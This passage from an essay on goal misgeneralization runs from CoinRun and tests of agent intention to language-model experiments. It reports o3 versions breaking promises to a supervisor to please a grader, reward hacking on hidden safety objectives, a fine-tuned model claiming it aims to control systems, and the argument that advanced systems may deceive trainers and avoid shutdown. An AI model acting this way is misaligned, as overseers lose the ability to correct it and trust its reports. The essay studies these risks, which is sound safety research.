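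In the paper's behavioural test, the standard CoinRun agent didn't change course for a coin right in front of it. The paper concludes that the agent didn't intend to get the coin, which doesn't require saying what its goal was. But the paper concedes that checking every set of outcomes isn't feasible, so the result doesn't rule out the coin as one reason among several. One of the maze mice was attracted to both the cheese and the corner. An agent similarly attracted to both the coin and the right-hand end might also keep running.

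The result also doesn't show that the agent had some other goal, because a falling stone wouldn't change course for a coin either. To show that the agent had a goal, we would have to find an outcome that changed its behavior when the outcome was guaranteed. The levels with a permeable wall come close to testing two candidates, reaching the wall and reaching the place where levels used to end. The agent always ran on past both, so apparently neither was its reason for running. The remaining candidate is moving right. A conveyor belt that carried the character right whatever it did would test this, since an agent that only wanted to be further right could stop pressing the key to run. If the agent kept pressing it, that would be a reason to doubt that it had any goal at all.

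Putting a coin in front of the agent doesn't quite meet the definition either, because it makes the coin easy to get but not guaranteed. A stricter test would be to award the coin whatever the agent did, let the level continue, and see whether the agent still ran.

The agent would also have to notice the change. In another of the paper's examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Intention depends on what the agent believes, so an agent that wanted the coin and believed it was at the right-hand end would intend to get the coin even as it ran past it. The paper proves that the behavioural test matches this subjective notion of intention if the agent does the best thing for its goals under every change to its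 environment, and changes its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so. An agent with a false belief about the coin doesn't meet the first condition.

We could also apply the test to the training process instead of the trained network. Suppose the researchers had awarded the coin in every training level whatever the agent did. Every way of playing would have earned 10, so the reward wouldn't have favoured running right, and training would probably have produced a different policy. By this version of the test, the coin *was* the reason the agent ran right. This is close to the argument from selection, and it raises the same question of whether the reason training produced a behaviour is also the agent's reason for it.

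### A wrong goal or a missing skill

One problem with the view that the agent failed at its own goal is that it would make the best-known example of goal misgeneralization a failure of capability. If the agent's goal is still the coin, its goal is fine, and it only lacks the ability to find a coin that isn't at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding the reward. Runs that missed the coin would then belong with those in which the agent died or got stuck.

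Whether an agent lacks a capability depends on what it was trying to do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. They use "try" in a thin sense: a model tries to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the same definition.

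Harding and Sharadin also suggest a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when we change something that matters to the task, and stay the same when we change something that doesn't. A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should give a different answer if we replace 23 with 24, but not if we replace "plus" with "+". A model told to answer 57 to every question will get this sum right, but it isn't trying to add.

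The CoinRun agent moves in almost the same way when the coin is moved, even though the coin's position matters to the task of getting it. By this test, the agent isn't trying to get the coin. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards attempts at something else, so it would discard nearly all of these runs and leave almost no evidence about whether the agent could get a moved coin if it tried. The runs don't show a lack of skill, which fits the view that the agent had a different goal.

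But an agent that never tries is an awkward case for their account. They discuss a language model that training has made so harmless that it would never try to produce hate speech, however cleverly someone prompted it. We would want to say it had lost the ability, yet it may be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest also requiring that the model could, in practice, do something that would lead to the result. The CoinRun agent arguably meets this requirement, since it can make all the moves needed to reach a nearby coin, but nothing in the way it chooses moves would make it go there.

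Someone who thinks the agent's goal is the coin can accept Harding and Sharadin's definition but reject their test. They can argue that the best explanation of why the agent runs is that running used to get it coins, so it was trying to get the coin in every test run and usually failed. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may not settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to look inside the model. They designed their test for language models and leave open which test would suit reinforcement-learning agents.

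Even on this view, it is misleading to say that the agent *lost* a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has only memorized the vases he has seen. If he worked for an auctioneer who handled only those vases, he would have the ability his job required without having the general one. Similarly, the agent can still get coins at the right-hand end, but it never learned to find them anywhere else.

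The line between goals and skills is clearer in a system with separate parts for each. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent that uses one learned model to predict where a sequence of moves will lead and another to estimate the reward for getting there. If PlaNet played CoinRun and ran past the coin, either model could be at fault. The prediction model might wrongly predict that running right leads to a coin, or it might correctly predict an empty corner that the reward model rates highly. Better predictions would correct the first fault but could make the second worse.

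No one has found separate parts for goals and skills in the CoinRun agent's policy. If there is also no fact about whether its goal is the coin, there is no fact about whether missing the coin was a failure of skill. The agent still crossed the level competently and didn't do what its designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires little more than that, since it concerns only the objective the agent appears to pursue.

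### What the argument for danger needs

Some harms don't depend on whether an agent has a goal. Suppose an automated crane learned to load containers onto a ship that always docked at the same berth. One day the ship docks elsewhere, and the crane lowers a container onto a fishing boat at the usual berth. The boat's crew are in the same danger whether the crane's goal was to load the ship, its goal was to put the container at that berth, or it had no goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that even a narrow capability can have serious consequences if it operates through a powerful interface.

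The crane's inner workings matter more when somebody tries to stop it. If harbour staff put a barrier round the berth, a crane that only repeats learned movements will hit the barrier or stall. A crane that predicts the results of its movements and chooses those that get the container to the berth may find a way over it. We can't tell from the first accident which kind of crane it is.

Ngo and colleagues' argument for large-scale danger concerns systems of the second kind. They say a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. They expect advanced systems to plan towards goals that cover long periods and unfamiliar situations, and to learn some goals that conflict with what people want. Many such goals would give a system reasons to acquire resources, influence people and avoid being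 switched off, because these help with almost any large aim.

This argument doesn't require a particular goal. If a system could be said to have any of a dozen ambitious goals, and staying switched on would help with all of them, it has a reason to avoid being switched off whichever goal we attribute to it. By the same reasoning, "its goal is not to get the coin" was true of three candidates at once. Ngo and colleagues cite a similar result by Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards high-power situations.

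The argument applies only to systems that choose actions by predicting their outcomes, and the CoinRun agent may not do this. An agent that only moves right and jumps over obstacles wouldn't work out that someone might switch it off. A system that does predict outcomes must have states that can be wrong about them, so the argument depends on some inner representation. But it doesn't require settling every question about what those states represent.

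The danger is harder to judge if the intended goal is still among the candidates. Ngo and colleagues accept that a system may learn several goals and that any aligned ones may prevent serious misbehaviour, but they doubt that this is reliable. In their example, a system has learned to be honest and also to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, some of its many ways of making money will probably be honest by its standard but dishonest by ours. A goal that matches the intended one in every familiar case may still differ from it in unfamiliar cases, and a system that is good at finding new strategies is more likely to reach those cases.

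Their argument about deception applies only to a system with a more definite goal. Such a system behaves well in training because it predicts that its trainers would change its goals if it misbehaved. It has to distinguish what its trainers reward from what it favours, and expect a later situation in which the two lead to different actions. An agent that had always found the coin at the right-hand end, and could not imagine a level where it was elsewhere, would have no reason to deceive its trainers, though it could still run past the coin the first time someone moved it.

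## The same question about language-model agents

The CoinRun agent could not describe its goal. A language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, can describe the coin, the right-hand end of the level and the difference between them. It becomes an agent when a program carries out what it writes, for example by running its code or making its chosen move in a game. If an agent can only have goals about things it represents, a language model can have many more goals than the CoinRun agent could, such as following its instructions, doing what its developers want or getting a high score from whatever evaluates its work.

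### What each stage of training selects for

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network takes in part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. All later training is called fine-tuning. In one common kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers. A second network, called a reward model, is trained to predict which answer they prefer, and its scores serve as the reward for training the language model.

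*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) argues that pretraining and later training by human reviewers give a model different functions. Williams follows Shea in counting an outcome as a success if it strengthened the system's dispositions. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model with only pretraining that completed "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would still have predicted correctly what people write. A model that reviewers had trained to give true answers would be mistaken if it wrote the same word. Pretraining never penalizes a continuation for being false, but reviewers reject answers because of what they mean.

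The claim about pretraining is the safer of the two. Reviewers reward what they believe to be true, so a false answer that convinced them would have received as much reward as a true one. In CoinRun, touching the coin and receiving the reward always coincided during training, but in fine-tuning, truth and approval differed whenever a reviewer made a mistake, and training then favoured approval. Williams could reply that reviewers mostly approved of true answers because they were true, so truth helped strengthen the model's habits. Both points are correct, so truth and approval remain competing candidates for the model's goal.

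The function of a model's answers also doesn't settle what its inner states are about. A pretrained model might predict text using something like a map of the real world, or it might rely only on which place names tend to occur together. Williams suggests altering the network's internal arrangement to fit the world better, then altering it to fit the word statistics better, and seeing which change helps the model more at its task. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. When they pushed two models' internal activity away from a city's true coordinates, the models got worse at naming the city's country. But these models had only pretraining, so Williams thinks Chen and colleagues should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. They also didn't test the word statistics.

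Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so the effects of the two stages may interact. Brown and Young studied this with small maze agents. When the target objects in two successive stages shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value that feature more, and valued the new object's other feature less than they otherwise would have. Language models may not behave this way, but the result shows that what a stage of training selects for can depend on what the agent already values.

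### A longer list of rival goals

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists goals that might emerge in Agent-3, an imagined AI system that can do a research engineer's work. Its developers train it on a huge range of tasks and score it against a written specification of how it should behave. The table gives the main reasons for and against expecting each goal. The last column shows the probabilities that Kokotajlo and two other forecasters gave to each goal featuring prominently in the system's behaviour. They add up to more than 100% because several goals can be prominent at once.

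| Candidate goal | Reason to expect it | Reason to doubt it | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the written specification | Developers may train the system towards it | Training may reward breaking it, for example by seeming honest | 25%, 5%, 40% |
| Do what the developers intended | A capable system can tell what they meant | Developers' intentions differ and are vaguer than the document | 15%, 30%, 40% |
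| Follow a distorted version of either | Some parts are easier to train than others | A system with the wrong goal may not think in these terms at all | 70%, 40%, 50% |
| Get reward | Training may reinforce trying to get reward most strongly | Few people care mainly about their own reinforcement | 50%, 5%, 20% |
| Pursue a proxy | Many things go along with reward in training | The intended goals go along with reward too | 50%, 80%, 50% |
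| Something else | Systems pick up ideas from their training text | It is hard to say why any particular one would develop | 50%, 90%, 50% |

The forecasters disagree most about whether agents will pursue reward. The argument for expecting this is that an agent pursuing anything else will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will then correct it. But such corrections may be very rare or never happen, which is how an agent that only ran right could get through CoinRun's training. As an example of a proxy, Kokotajlo describes a system that has played thousands of computer games and come to like making scores go up. If someone added a shiny score counter to its office messaging software, it might neglect its work to raise the number.

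A system may also combine goals. In a weighted compromise, it balances them against each other in every situation. In an "if-else" compromise, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest, like a company that maximizes profit until a disaster strikes nearby and then devotes itself to relief. Kokotajlo interprets the cheese-seeking maze agent as making an if-else compromise, in which it goes to the corner and looks for cheese only once it is there. Mini and colleagues' statistics suggest something closer to a weighted compromise, because the agent was more likely to leave the route to the corner when the cheese was close.

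A conditional goal can be determinate even if it takes a long sentence to state. But the more conditions we add to fit an agent's behaviour, the more the "goal" looks like a list of what the agent does in each situation, and the less it explains.

### Changing what a model believes

Moving the coin in CoinRun left it unclear whether the agent had a different goal or a false belief. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed a model's beliefs by training two copies of it, each on a different set of made-up documents. One set implied that the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

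A model that followed its developers over the grader would break the promise more often after reading the second set than the first, and the reverse would hold for a model that followed the grader. The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap widened from 16 to 78 percentage points.

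Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that training on such documents doesn't always produce the intended belief, especially when the belief is implausible. This makes a null result weaker evidence, but it can't easily explain a gap this wide, because a model that ignored the documents would have behaved the same way in both conditions. The documents might instead have taught the model to prefer one kind of behaviour for reasons unrelated to graders. However, Højmark and colleagues found that over the same run the models also sided increasingly with the grader on trivial matters of coding style, while their choices between other authorities changed little.

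The preferences were put in training documents because models can recognize a test in the prompt. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a trap and wrote its code in the user's style.

The experiment shows that the late model's beliefs about what was rewarded had a large effect on its behavior. It doesn't show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both. The steps of the causal chain that CoinRun left unresolved are therefore still a problem here, although the agent can now represent one of them, reward.

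### When the examples fit two values

Fine-tuning examples can fit more than one set of values, just as the CoinRun agent's training levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, fit more than one goal. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of a pretrained model on different documents. One set of documents explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by the value of affordability, and the other explained them by a liking for American things. Both copies then had the same fine-tuning on those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

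Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a closer analogue of CoinRun in which models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The models could follow a Charter, which assigns work to the qualified crews with the fewest runs that year regardless of price, or a rule called Coin, which picks the cheapest option. The researchers gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter and others documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which the same crew satisfied both rules.

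When the rules disagreed, the Charter models followed the Charter 90% of the time and the profit models chose the cheap crew 92% of the time. Both groups had the same fine-tuning examples, so the difference came from the documents. In CoinRun, researchers have to guess why the network learned to run right instead of seeking coins, but in this experiment the researchers supplied the cause themselves.

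That cause doesn't fit easily with the theory that an agent's goal is whatever its behaviour was selected for bringing about. Training on the documents rewarded the network for predicting text about the Charter, and training on the examples rewarded choices that satisfied both rules equally. Training never favoured following the Charter over saving money. Someone who holds the theory must say either that the two models had the same goal or that the documents changed which disposition the later training strengthened. The second answer is more plausible, but it makes the goal depend partly on the network's existing dispositions, which the record of rewards doesn't capture.

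The effect of the documents was also easy to weaken. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the rival rule, the Charter models' rate of following the Charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit models' rate of choosing the cheap crew fell from 92% to 46%. In CoinRun, too, 2% was enough to make a large difference. When two goals call for the same behaviour in nearly all of training, a few examples where they differ can affect a model's behaviour more than a great deal of instruction about which goal is right.

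### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested both the behaviour and the inner states of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. They gave it a text picture of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from fully open to maze-like. The researchers compared each move with the best available one.

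The model chose the best available move less often as the grids became larger and more cluttered, from about 97% of the time on the smallest grids to about 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the goal's location rather than favouring one direction, a habit that a reflected level would have exposed in the CoinRun agent.

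Then they added a key and a locked door that blocked the path. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Its success rate was 71%, against 76% on the same grid without a key.

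Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, the useless key attracts the model much as keys attract the agent in Keys and Chests, except that the attraction comes from text about games and not from reward for using keys. The attraction is also much weaker, since the model reached the goal in 99% of the runs with a useless key and no door.

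To examine the model's inner states, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate networks meant to decode information from a larger network's activity. The best kind identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It placed the agent and the goal on average less than two squares from their true positions, but it was much worse at finding walls. The researchers then checked the model's moves against the map the probe had decoded. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one.

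This kind of evidence, which nobody has for CoinRun, could show that an agent went wrong through a false belief while its goal stayed the same. It is suggestive but not conclusive, because there are only four possible moves and often two good ones, so some mistakes will look like good moves on a faulty map by chance. The model's moves fitted the real grid better than the single most likely decoded map, but they fitted best when the analysis allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal.

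Mini and colleagues sent their maze mouse to a new place by editing a single number. When Arghal and colleagues altered GPT-OSS-20B's activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. The probes show that the network contains information about the goal's location, but we don't know whether the model uses it in the form that the probes read. In any case, the location of the goal square is something the model believes rather than something it desires. The probes didn't test for a desire to go there, which, if the model has one, came from the prompt and from earlier training in following instructions.

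### Asking the model

It would be easier to ask a language model what its goal is, as we could ask the childless couple, but training shapes the model's answers as it shapes the rest of its behavior. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), narrowly fine-tuned models contradicted themselves when asked about their goals more than once. One model said that it aimed to gain control of any system it was part of. In another answer, it denied having hidden goals and then offered to tell the user whatever they wanted to hear. The paper's hypothesis is that the original model's strong tendency towards harmless answers was still active and mixed with the new tendency.

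Smith and colleagues give several reasons why it is hard to attribute beliefs and goals to language models. They argue that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us infer the third. We can work out what an animal believes from what it does because we know roughly what animals want, such as food, safety and mates. With a language model we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, so its actions fit too many combinations of the two.

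A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt, and it readily plays roles. If it says something false after reading an odd scenario, it may be lying, it may now believe the scenario, or it may be playing a character. We often detect people's lies when their actions contradict their words, but a model that only converses has no actions apart from its words. Smith and colleagues think agents that use tools may be better subjects because their actions can be compared with their words.

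They also distinguish conditioned behaviour from planned behaviour. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining opens the door, and if it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests habit. The late version of o3 passed a similar test. It broke its promise far less often when the documents changed its beliefs about what would be rewarded, whereas a fixed habit of breaking promises would not have depended on those beliefs.

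Smith and colleagues accept that some indeterminacy would remain even with perfect evidence. For example, someone who has left a keycard at home may have no exact belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. This indeterminacy is mild, because everybody agrees that the card is not at the office. The rival goals in the Charter experiment differ more seriously, because they lead to different choices of crew.

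### Knowing what was meant and caring about it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a language model's understanding makes serious misgeneralization less likely. This is part of his criticism of the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He accepts that goals misgeneralize to some degree, but points out that many known examples depend on very simple systems. He expects the range of errors to narrow as systems become more capable and meet more environments, much as it does in humans. An agent that has only played one game may hoard keys, but any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

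Thorstad put the strategy to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. It rejected the strategy because the game gave points for chests, not keys. When he asked what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares had already answered an argument of this kind. He granted that GPT-4 could explain why drugging isolated people doesn't count as making them happy. He expected any AI powerful enough to transform the world to understand what people mean by happiness, but said the hard part was getting it to pursue what they mean. Even if developers rewarded an AI for making people happy and separately taught it what people mean by the word, the concept it pursued could differ from the one it could explain.

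In the Charter experiment, models that had seen a few conflicting examples mostly stopped following the Charter. Yet in conversation they knew its rules about as well as models that had seen none, and claimed about as often to prefer following rules to making a profit. Someone who only asked them, as Thorstad asked GPT-4o, would have missed the difference in behavior. In a further experiment with reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues found that a model often used the Charter in its written reasoning, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheap crew anyway. They aren't sure whether it ignored the rules or failed to remember some of them, so this result is weaker evidence that a model can know the rules without having the goal of following them.

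Højmark and colleagues report something similar in a more capable model. The late version of o3 broke its promise even when its reasoning acknowledged the conflict between what the grader rewarded and what its developers wanted. This also answers the point about simple systems, since o3 is very different from an agent that has only played one game. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier language models scored well on the visible reward in text versions of simple safety puzzles but failed a hidden safety objective. That result is less relevant to Soares's distinction, because a model that fails an objective it was never shown isn't necessarily indifferent to it.

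A model's explanations can differ from its choices in a task partly because training shapes them differently. Its explanations persist because they match text that people wrote or because reviewers liked them, while its choices persist because they matched the examples or earned reward in the task. Feedback on one need not correct the other, so a model can become very good at saying what the designers meant while its choices follow whatever the task rewarded. GPT-4o's answer about the chests is good evidence that it can say what the designers meant, but someone would have to put it in the game to learn what it would choose.

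Thorstad still has a point about errors that come from ignorance. The CoinRun agent could not know that the coin mattered, but a language model can use the rules it is given, and GPT-OSS-20B usually walked past the useless key. Understanding can also help shape what a model pursues. Li and colleagues found that documents explaining the intended values, followed by fine-tuning, cut one model's rate of harmful actions in tests from 68% to 5%. But understanding also lets a model aim at its grader's approval, which a simple game-playing agent could not do. More capable systems should therefore make fewer mistakes like the CoinRun agent's but have more opportunity to aim at approval.

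"Caring" may also be a matter of degree. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the Charter's choice of crew cost than the cheapest one. Models without conflicting examples kept to the Charter as the difference grew. Models with 2% conflicting examples followed it less and less, which suggests a weighted compromise in which the Charter still influenced the choice when the difference was small. On that reading, these models did more than recite the Charter, but its rules were not their goal.

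These experiments don't refute Thorstad's conclusion, which depends on how far a goal departs from what people want. They involve broken promises on coding tasks, overlooked trading crews and a few detours for a key. None comes close to showing an AI system that would accept humanity's disempowerment to achieve its goal. But the experiments do undermine one of his reasons for expecting such departures to stay small, which is that the system could explain why they would be mistakes.
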